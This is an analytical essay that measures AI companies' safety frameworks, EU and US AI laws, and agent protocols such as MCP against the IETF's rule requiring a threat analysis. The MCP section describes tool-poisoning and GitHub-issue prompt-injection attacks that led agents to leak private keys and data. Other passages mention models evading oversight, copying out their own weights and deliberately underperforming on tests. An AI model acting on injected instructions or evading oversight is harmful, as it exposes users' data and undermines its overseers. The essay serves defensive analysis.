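Regulators in two industries have made security analysis part of the process of bringing a product to market. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they have processes to keep a device secure and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale. The law does not mention threat modelling, though the FDA recommends it in guidance that is formally non-binding.

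United Nations Regulation 155 sets a more explicit rule for vehicles. Before an authority can approve a vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment of it and deal with the risks it identifies. The manufacturer must consider the threats listed in an annex. The European Union applied the regulation to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles two years later. Manufacturers must also report to the authority at least once a year on what their monitoring has found, including new attacks.

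Both rules are closer to the AI proposal than a classroom exercise is, but their existence doesn't show that devices or cars have become safer. Counting reported vulnerabilities could easily mislead, because a company required to look for weaknesses will probably report more of them. Because the European dates were staggered, researchers could run a better test by having the same testers attack similar cars approved shortly before and after July 2022 and comparing how many serious flaws they find.

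## What company safety frameworks contain, measured against the internet rule

AI developers wrote their own safety frameworks, and each chose its own headings, so anyone who wants to know which attackers a company has ruled out has to search each document differently. RFC 3552, the IETF's guide to security sections, provides a common set of questions: who the attackers are, which attacks are in scope, which are out of scope and why, and what risk remains.

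Anthropic reached version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in July 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that this framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that a rewrite was under way (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for the models that Californian and European law regulate, which applies to models it has released and to some internal ones where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight.

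### From a harm to a safeguard

To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a threat model, which describes a harm and how it might come about. The company then works out what capabilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely, and sets the threshold there. The threshold determines what the evaluations test for and when the company must add safeguards.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, set out the early steps unusually clearly, because Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and then considered whether a model would uniquely enable one. In one scenario, a model automatically carries out an entire attack on a company whose software is fully up to date, from the break-in to a ransom demand or the theft of trade secrets.

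OpenAI worked through a similar danger in full when it handled its Astra model in 2026. A criminal gang that wanted to break into a power company's computers might have to find an unknown flaw in a well-protected system and write a program to exploit it, which few gangs have the skills to do. A model that could do this work by itself would remove that obstacle, so OpenAI set its highest cyber threshold, called Critical, at that point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without human direction.

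The 2025 framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the lower threshold, High. A model that reaches the higher threshold, Critical, also needs them during development, because it could do damage if someone stole it or if it misbehaved in the laboratory.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level.

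Constantin reports that OpenAI's safeguards included pausing reinforcement learning for about two weeks and putting its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also added monitoring that checks the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, another of its models.

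According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards at the end of the process and assesses the residual risk. How sure the group has to be is less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's response to the 2025 text, praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance.

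The internet rule has no counterpart to the evaluation step. It requires an RFC's author to write an analysis, but it doesn't require anyone to build the protocol and attack it before publication. AI developers commit to testing the model itself, and METR found that they typically plan to do so during training and both before and after deployment. They need these tests because they can't tell from a model's design what it will be able to do once trained. But the company still has to choose which models to test and monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the abilities of the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and so had not been monitoring it.

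### The frameworks compared with RFC 3552

| RFC 3552 question | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and resources | People with undergraduate science degrees, funded teams, states | Novices and experts for biological and chemical weapons; no particular attacker for cyber | Actors with low to medium resources for weapons of mass destruction |
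| Attacks and failures in scope | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Exclusions and reasons | Some insiders, with reasons; no cyber threshold, without a specific reason | Risks that fail five published criteria | Less severe harms, left to Google's other policies |
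| Residual risk | Every risk report must assess it | Internal advisory group assesses it | Governance body must accept it before general release |
| Assumptions about rivals | Some protections are realistic only if rivals adopt them | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Some protections help society only if rivals adopt them |
| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | At the company's discretion |
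| Publication | Policy, and redacted risk reports every three to six months | Framework, and test results with major releases | Framework, and reports on some models |

Anthropic describes its attackers in more detail than most protocol designers do. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons assumes a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold when it can replace the specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred people in the world. A reviewer could design a test from that description. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes only what the model can do, so it is harder to judge whether a safeguard such as an identity check would stop the people OpenAI is worried about.

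As the row on assumptions shows, all three companies make some of their protections depend on what their competitors do. This has no real parallel among internet protocols. An IETF author cannot leave a protocol open to a known attack on the grounds that another protocol has the same weakness.

### What the companies leave out of scope

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop thieves from taking a model's weights. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope. In May 2025, version 2.2 of the policy extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

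Anthropic said in the changelog that the main danger was large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, and that it thought a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards) was a likelier route to this than theft. It added that only a few employees could steal a model. Giving these reasons meets the RFC 3552 requirement to list exclusions "(and why!)", and lets outsiders dispute them. But one employee who posted stolen weights online would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, so it is not very reassuring that few employees could do it. The change also came eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. An outside reviewer would reasonably have asked about the timing, though it doesn't show a bad motive.

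The current policy treats insiders much more seriously at its highest threshold, where AI can automate the work of large research teams. It recommends controls at that level on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

It is harder to find out why the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Anthropic says only that the policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that other documents deal with other concerns. The company may think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic, or that a threshold would be a poor way to manage them. A reviewer would need to know which, because new evidence about what models can do is much more relevant to the first reason than to the second.

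OpenAI uses general criteria to decide which risks to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new compared with what earlier technology allowed, and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria led OpenAI to drop persuasion from its framework in 2025 and handle it through other policies. The criteria are public and fairly easy to apply, but requiring a risk to be measurable could exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI partly covers this gap with a second list of research topics, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests, but those topics have no thresholds.

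### Thresholds that readers can interpret differently

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research turned out to be ambiguous, much like some of the RPKI standards.

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April.

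Anthropic now gives a numerical example. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that rate give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that gain arrives in one year. The doubling counts as crossing the threshold only if it plausibly results from automation and looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

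In July Anthropic also had to decide whether the threshold would be met if AI did a great deal of research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A structured review before February might have raised both this question and the earlier one. But readers could raise the earlier question only because Anthropic had published the wording, so the episode also supports publication.

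xAI avoided this kind of ambiguity in its framework of August 2025 by setting numbers. It would deploy a system if, among other things, the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. Two readers would easily agree on whether a model had passed. They might not agree that the number is low enough. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a well-designed filter may refuse the same question every time, but the number alone does not settle that.

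### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to a threat analysis that AI companies publish regularly. Anthropic requires each report to explain how the company chose which threats to assess, describe those threats, present the evidence on what its models can do, and list the safeguards with some discussion of how well they work. For each threat, the report must also assess "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". RFC 3552 only recommends describing residual risk, so Anthropic's rule is stricter here. The company must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and identify where its practice departed from the previous report.

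In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it found it increasingly hard to rule out that the model had, and the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The report is an early version of what the AI proposal calls a failure analysis. Publishing it was a sensible response to an uncertain test, because the company did the extra work without first having to prove that the model was dangerous.

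The timing fits the proposal less well. The reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. A significantly more capable public model gets a separate analysis on release. For a riskier model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to produce the analysis after it recognises the risk, so staff may already be using the model by then.

Approval also rests with the company. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous.

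Anthropic brings in outside reviewers late, sending them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It must commission a full review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms if they don't reveal confidential details. They also judge whether the redactions were reasonable, which is a good way to address the risk that publishing a full threat analysis could help an attacker.

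These reviewers probably see more than an IETF security reviewer, who gets only the public draft, but unlike an area director, they can't delay anything. They can only embarrass the company, though the company hopes to move towards finishing reviews before the board sees the report.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply earlier, before a frontier reinforcement learning run begins or continues. They cover technical safeguards, company decision-making, and incident investigation.

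*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most useful details. The safety case must cover how training might teach bad behaviour, how well the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs) contains it, and how staff will monitor it. Another staff member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

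The dissent report gives somebody the job of looking for missed threats, which could help because the STRIDE experiments showed that people don't realise how many they miss. But the dissenter works for the same company and may share the training team's assumptions, just as the designers of OAuth all assumed that a client would deal with one known server.

The guidelines also require a plan for pausing all affected training if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability. DKIM's designers had no such plan for replay. Under the training rule, a run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority warning within a set time.

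OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them. The safety cases are open to internal oversight bodies, and auditors must have enough access to check them. The promise to publish covers the findings of incident investigations, so the public may learn what was wrong with a safety case only after it has failed. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

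Google DeepMind also relies on safety cases. If a model reaches one of the company's thresholds, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

A safety case applies only to a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes publishing a model's weights from giving customers access through the company's servers, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to its context. An argument based on monitoring could hold for a model on the company's servers but fail once anyone can download the weights and run them unmonitored.

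### The UK's cyber template

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped publish a template for a cyber safety case in November 2024. Developers can use the template to argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm.

The top claim is that the AI model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this claim into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone with little technical training might use the AI model to find flaws in a water company's software. For each risk model, the developer picks test tasks that stand in for the real attack, decides what tools and help the AI model will get, and reports the results. If the AI model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it would also fail at the attack, and uses this to support the top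 claim.

This spells out an argument that ordinary test results leave unstated. A reader can ask whether somebody forgot a type of attacker, the tasks were harder than the real attack, or a more skilled tester could have got better results from the model. RFC 3552 asks for a similar list of attackers and attacks, but doesn't ask authors to connect every item to evidence.

The template can't show that the list of risk models is complete, and it has become less useful for the most capable models. After placing Astra at the Critical threshold, its developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer must instead show that its safeguards will hold up against people trying to defeat them, which is harder than showing that a model fails a fixed set of tasks.

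### Outside assessments

METR, which introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, describes what they have in common in its comparison but does not grade them. METR also reports that developers intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the companies' frameworks. Under its own method, published in February 2025, a company first sets a limit on the risk it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a size of harm. The company then links a measure of danger to a measure of protection, which together should keep the risk below that limit. In an invented example, if a model solves more than 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, its filters must block 99.9 percent of harmful requests.

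In a review of twelve frameworks from late 2025, SaferAI's researchers applied 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The most common gaps included the lack of a numerical limit on risk and of a systematic search for unforeseen dangers. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so a good part of the shortfall came from not doing things that at least one competitor was already doing.

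These grades assess documents, so a company could raise its score by writing more without becoming safer. A numerical limit may also suggest a precision that nobody has, since there is little data on how often AI systems cause catastrophes. The finding about the missing search for unknown dangers is more persuasive, because that search is the core of a threat analysis.

In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a more basic criticism. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the frameworks assume developers will detect a dangerous ability in time and have an adequate safeguard ready, and that nobody has good grounds for that confidence. Anthropic had conceded part of this six months earlier, writing that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to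 predict how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold. A mandatory threat analysis would make developers state their assumptions about detection and safeguards, but it wouldn't give them a better way to measure the margin.

Others have criticised how easily a company can change its promises. GovAI's analysis of the February rewrite, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says that Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay only in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead or all its main competitors have strong protections. The company argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the loss of hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the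 company had always been able to revise them. A working group can also change a draft standard, but it needs the consent of people outside any one company.

Outside reviewers' access is also in dispute. In November 2026 OpenAI invited four organisations, including METR and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, to assess its training from the inside. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months at OpenAI. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. In either case, the developer controls how much the reviewers can see, whereas an IETF reviewer reads the same draft as the public.

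### Analysing the framework itself

Most of these documents analyse models, but the proposal would also require an analysis of the framework itself, covering how the policy could fail even if everyone followed it. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy, and publishes the new text and a record of the changes by the date the new version takes effect. It also commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its procedures. But it does not require anyone to look for weaknesses in a new version before adopting it.

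Anthropic discovered some of those weaknesses by using the policy. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic considered the risk small in every case. Because of the three-month deadline, teams had also rushed to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and the company extended the deadline to six months.

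The first policy had also required evaluations to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from a threshold. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish that safety margin, and Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. A reviewer in 2023 could have found this problem by asking how the company planned to measure the margin.

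## What AI laws and technical standards require

Several US states and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to have a safety framework. The laws differ mainly in how much they prescribe about the framework's contents and in who reads the analysis behind it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply with the Act by other means.

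The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, effectively requires a threat analysis, though it doesn't call it one. A company must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others through a structured process. For each risk, it must write scenarios, such as a gang using the model to shut down a hospital's computers, work out the steps by which the model could lead to that harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate".

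The Code calls working out these steps "risk modelling". Its glossary notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "threat modelling", which the drafters avoided because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

In some respects the Code is stricter than RFC 3552. Each company must name the attackers its security is designed to stop. At a minimum, these include a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The company must also plan for insider threats, which the Code defines to include an AI model that copies its own weights out of the company. By contrast, protocol designers who use the IETF's standard threat model can assume that the computers at each end are trustworthy.

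The Code also requires a company to report on each model and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. DKIM's threat analysis set no conditions for reopening a decision to accept a risk.

The report must describe how the company searched for risks, but the Code doesn't expressly require the company to list the risks it rejected and explain why. The Code also doesn't require anyone to look for weaknesses in a new framework before it takes effect. After a model's release, the company must assess every 12 months whether its framework is adequate, or sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is failing.

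### What the AI Office can do with a report

A company must complete its risk assessment before releasing a model and give its report to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models, by the release date. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately supplies an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The public may therefore be using a model before any official has read the full analysis. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

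Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says a company is exempt if it can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption seems reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also reduces independent testing during that time.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

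How closely officials read the reports will depend on staffing. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people, and that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years.

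### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework and follow it. It must describe how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its weights. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

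These duties require a company to explain how it assesses a danger, but it could comply without describing any attackers or listing what it left out of scope. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a company breaks its own framework, but no official can reject a framework for being weak.

This gives companies an incentive to write vague commitments, because precise ones are easier to break. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that a watchdog called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy. As with the RPKI standards, two readers interpreted the same sentence differently, but here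 they disagreed about whether a company had broken the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, the report listed how detailed a framework should be among the choices California still had to make. It also said that the state needed more capacity to evaluate models and had to make sure that companies reported enough about serious incidents. The report is a guide to carrying out the law, so it doesn't measure whether the law has made models safer. Some of its contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these issues: one writer now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser at OpenAI.

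California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office will read their safety frameworks but can't block a release.

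### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

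Of the three bills, MONITOR would create the strongest check, since an official could hold back a model much as an IETF area director holds back a specification. But all three rely heavily on testing, which can only show how a model behaves in the cases the evaluators thought to try. Outsiders would have trouble seeing what the tests had missed unless the regulator also required a written list of attackers and failures.

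### Standards for managing AI risk

A law can leave the detail to a technical standard, but most general AI standards require a process for finding risks without specifying an analysis that an outsider could check. Confirming that a developer regularly reviews its risks is different from reading its list of the ways harm could occur.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that follow it identify possible harms, record how likely and how large they are, and document the residual risk. These steps cover much of a threat analysis, but the framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides which parts to use and whether to share the results.

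NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models, which are general models that people adapt to many tasks, is also voluntary but is closer to a misuse analysis. The second draft, from January 2025, recommends that a developer describe who might misuse a model, what they would try to do and how much the model would help. It then recommends tests and safeguards for those threats, and disclosure of the results. It deliberately leaves out accidents, so a company could follow all of it without considering that a model might damage a system while trying to finish its task.

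ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard against which outside auditors can certify an organisation. The organisation must assess its AI risks, consider how foreseeable misuse could affect people and society, and have managers accept the residual risk. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard. The IETF has a similar requirement, but for attacks rather than defences. An auditor checks that the organisation follows and records these steps, but does not have to know enough about biological weapons or software exploits to notice a missing threat.

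The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act requires the provider of such a system to analyse foreseeable risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and to judge the residual risk acceptable. The provider must also describe this work in technical documentation that authorities can inspect. In most cases, though, the provider checks its own compliance before sale. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties apply to systems with particular uses, so they do not cover a frontier model as such.

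Organisations that want a list of threats can choose from several catalogues. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, sort attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 more detailed variants. One objective is to compromise communication, such as by impersonating an AI agent or tampering with its calls to a tool. They rate their catalogue as the only one that fully covers all seven of their criteria, but that rating is not independent. Still, a standard could adopt a catalogue like this as a minimum list, as RFC 3552 did with its six kinds of attack.

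### The Model Context Protocol

Standards for AI agents are the closest parallel to the IETF's work, because they specify how software from different makers communicates. Anthropic released the most widely used one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on November 25, 2024, without going through a standards body. MCP lets an AI application connect to outside data and tools. The application runs a client, which communicates with a server for each service. A calendar server, for instance, might offer a tool called "add event" with a written description that the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool.

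Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a specification, software for building clients and servers, and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services. Block and Apollo were among the first to adopt the protocol. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support soon afterwards. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The protocol became a common standard in about a year, without any requirement that an outside body approve a security analysis.

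The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), had a section on security. It warned that the protocol allowed "arbitrary data access and code execution paths", and set out the principles that users should consent to what happens to their data and that applications should treat tools with caution. It said the protocol could not enforce these principles and left them to software developers. It did not list attackers or attacks. It also had no standard way for a server to check who was connecting, though its designers said they were considering one.

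That omission might have been reasonable for servers running on the user's own computer, as they did in the first desktop version. But Willison (2024) noted on launch day that the specification already described how a client would connect to servers over the web. An RFC would have had to include an analysis of that use as well.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack called "tool poisoning". A malicious server offers a tool that looks harmless, such as one that adds two numbers. The tool's description contains a hidden instruction to read the user's private keys and include them in the request, so the model sends the keys to the server while the user sees only a sum. The following month, the company planted instructions in a public GitHub issue, a place where users report bugs. When the owner of the project asked an agent to look at open issues, the agent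 read the instructions, collected information from the owner's private projects and published it.

Both attacks were forms of prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as an instruction, and neither required a programming mistake. Security researchers had been writing about prompt injection since 2022, so a threat analysis in 2024 could have included both attacks. Nobody had a reliable fix, but the analysis could have included a warning against connecting one agent to both private data and untrusted text.

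Other weaknesses were ordinary bugs. In July 2025 the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program with more than 437,000 downloads that connects users to remote servers. A malicious server could reply with a web address containing commands, which the program would pass to the user's operating system. As with Heartbleed, testing with hostile input would have been more likely to catch this flaw than a longer security section.

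### What MCP's maintainers added

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added OAuth-based authorization in March 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), which they published in June, explains why the specification forbids token passthrough. A token is a digital pass that one service issues for a particular use, and passthrough means that an MCP server forwards a token issued for something else. This may bypass limits on how often someone can use the service, and the logs no longer show who did what.

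The current guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, pairs attacks with countermeasures. One such attack is the confused deputy. Suppose a user has allowed an MCP server to reach their online calendar, and the calendar service has recorded that consent. An attacker registers a new client with the same server and sends the user a link. If the user opens it, the calendar service recognises the server and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives the access code. As in OAuth's mix-up attack, this is possible because software adds new partners automatically.

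The maintainers now also document a trust model and a list of intentional behaviours that they do not count as vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol gives the common example of attacks between a client and a server that communicate directly on the same machine. RFC 3552 calls for this kind of exclusion. Companies can use the exclusions to see which protections they must supply themselves, but the first adopters did not have them. The November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025), still states that the protocol cannot enforce its main security principles.

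Outsiders have written their own threat analyses. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sorts threats into categories that include missing access control and failure to distinguish input from instructions, the weakness that tool poisoning exploits. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) examined MCP and three other agent protocols and found that standardised threat modelling remained limited. Both analyses came after many companies had built products on MCP, which made its design hard to change.

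### Agent protocols at the IETF and NIST

The IETF has a chance to do this earlier. A side meeting on standards for agents drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to the IETF blog post *Agentic AI standards* (January 2026). *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) then requested a formal session to decide whether to create a working group, and that session took place in Vienna on July 23.

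The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) lists three deliverables in its proposed charter: a protocol for maintaining sessions between agents and tools, a framework showing how the building blocks fit together, and documents on use cases, gaps and requirements. The list doesn't include a threat model, but DKIM's charter required approval of a threat analysis before the specifications could be submitted. Any RFC the agentproto group produced would still need a Security Considerations section, but the group could write it after settling the design.

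The charter also rules out work on "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating, although the protocol could prompt a user to confirm an action. This limit is understandable, since an IETF group can hardly fix how models behave. But a threat analysis that covered only the protocol would leave out one of the main dangers of connecting agents to tools, which is that an agent may misuse a valid permission.

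The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record that Stephen Farrell, who had tried to revise the IETF's attacker model in 2020, worried that nobody had shown how to pass such complicated authorization information between agents safely. Cullen Jennings, one of the proponents, said that some uses might not be solvable with reasonable security today. In a non-binding show of hands, 154 people favoured forming a group and 51 opposed it, but only 38 thought the initial scope was correct, while 124 did not. The chairs returned discussion of the scope to the mailing list, where somebody could still propose a threat analysis.

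An early analysis would be written while the protocols were still changing. One participant pointed out that MCP was about to remove sessions just as the IETF was considering a protocol to provide them. The analysis could still cover the attackers and the weaknesses common to any such design, as Fenton's did for DKIM.

An individual draft, *Agent Principal Binding* (2026), offers a more practical tool. Protocol authors fill in a table that lists, for each security claim (such as which user an agent represents), the field that carries the claim, who verifies it, and what must happen if the check fails. A reviewer could easily spot a blank cell. In November, another IETF session considered standards for logging and auditing, which could help investigators after an incident but would not replace an analysis beforehand.

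In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about security threats to AI agents and ways to reduce them. In February it launched an initiative on agent standards, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST did not promise a threat model for any particular protocol when it announced this work.

### The closest equivalent to the IETF rule

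| Instrument | Written threat analysis | Who reviews it | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF rule | Required for each specification | Area directors, volunteers and the public | Before publication | No publication |
| EU Code of Practice | Required for each model, as risk modelling | AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | Due by release | Fines and restrictions under the AI Act |
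| California's SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | The public; state officials for internal use | Summaries due at release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | New state office | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Act rules on high-risk systems | Required, including foreseeable misuse | Usually the provider | Before sale, from December 2027 | Fines |
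| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments | Certification auditors | At regular audits | Loss of certificate |
| NIST framework and misuse guidance | Recommended | Nobody in particular | Organisation decides | None |
| MCP | No requirement | Maintainers and volunteers | No fixed point | None |

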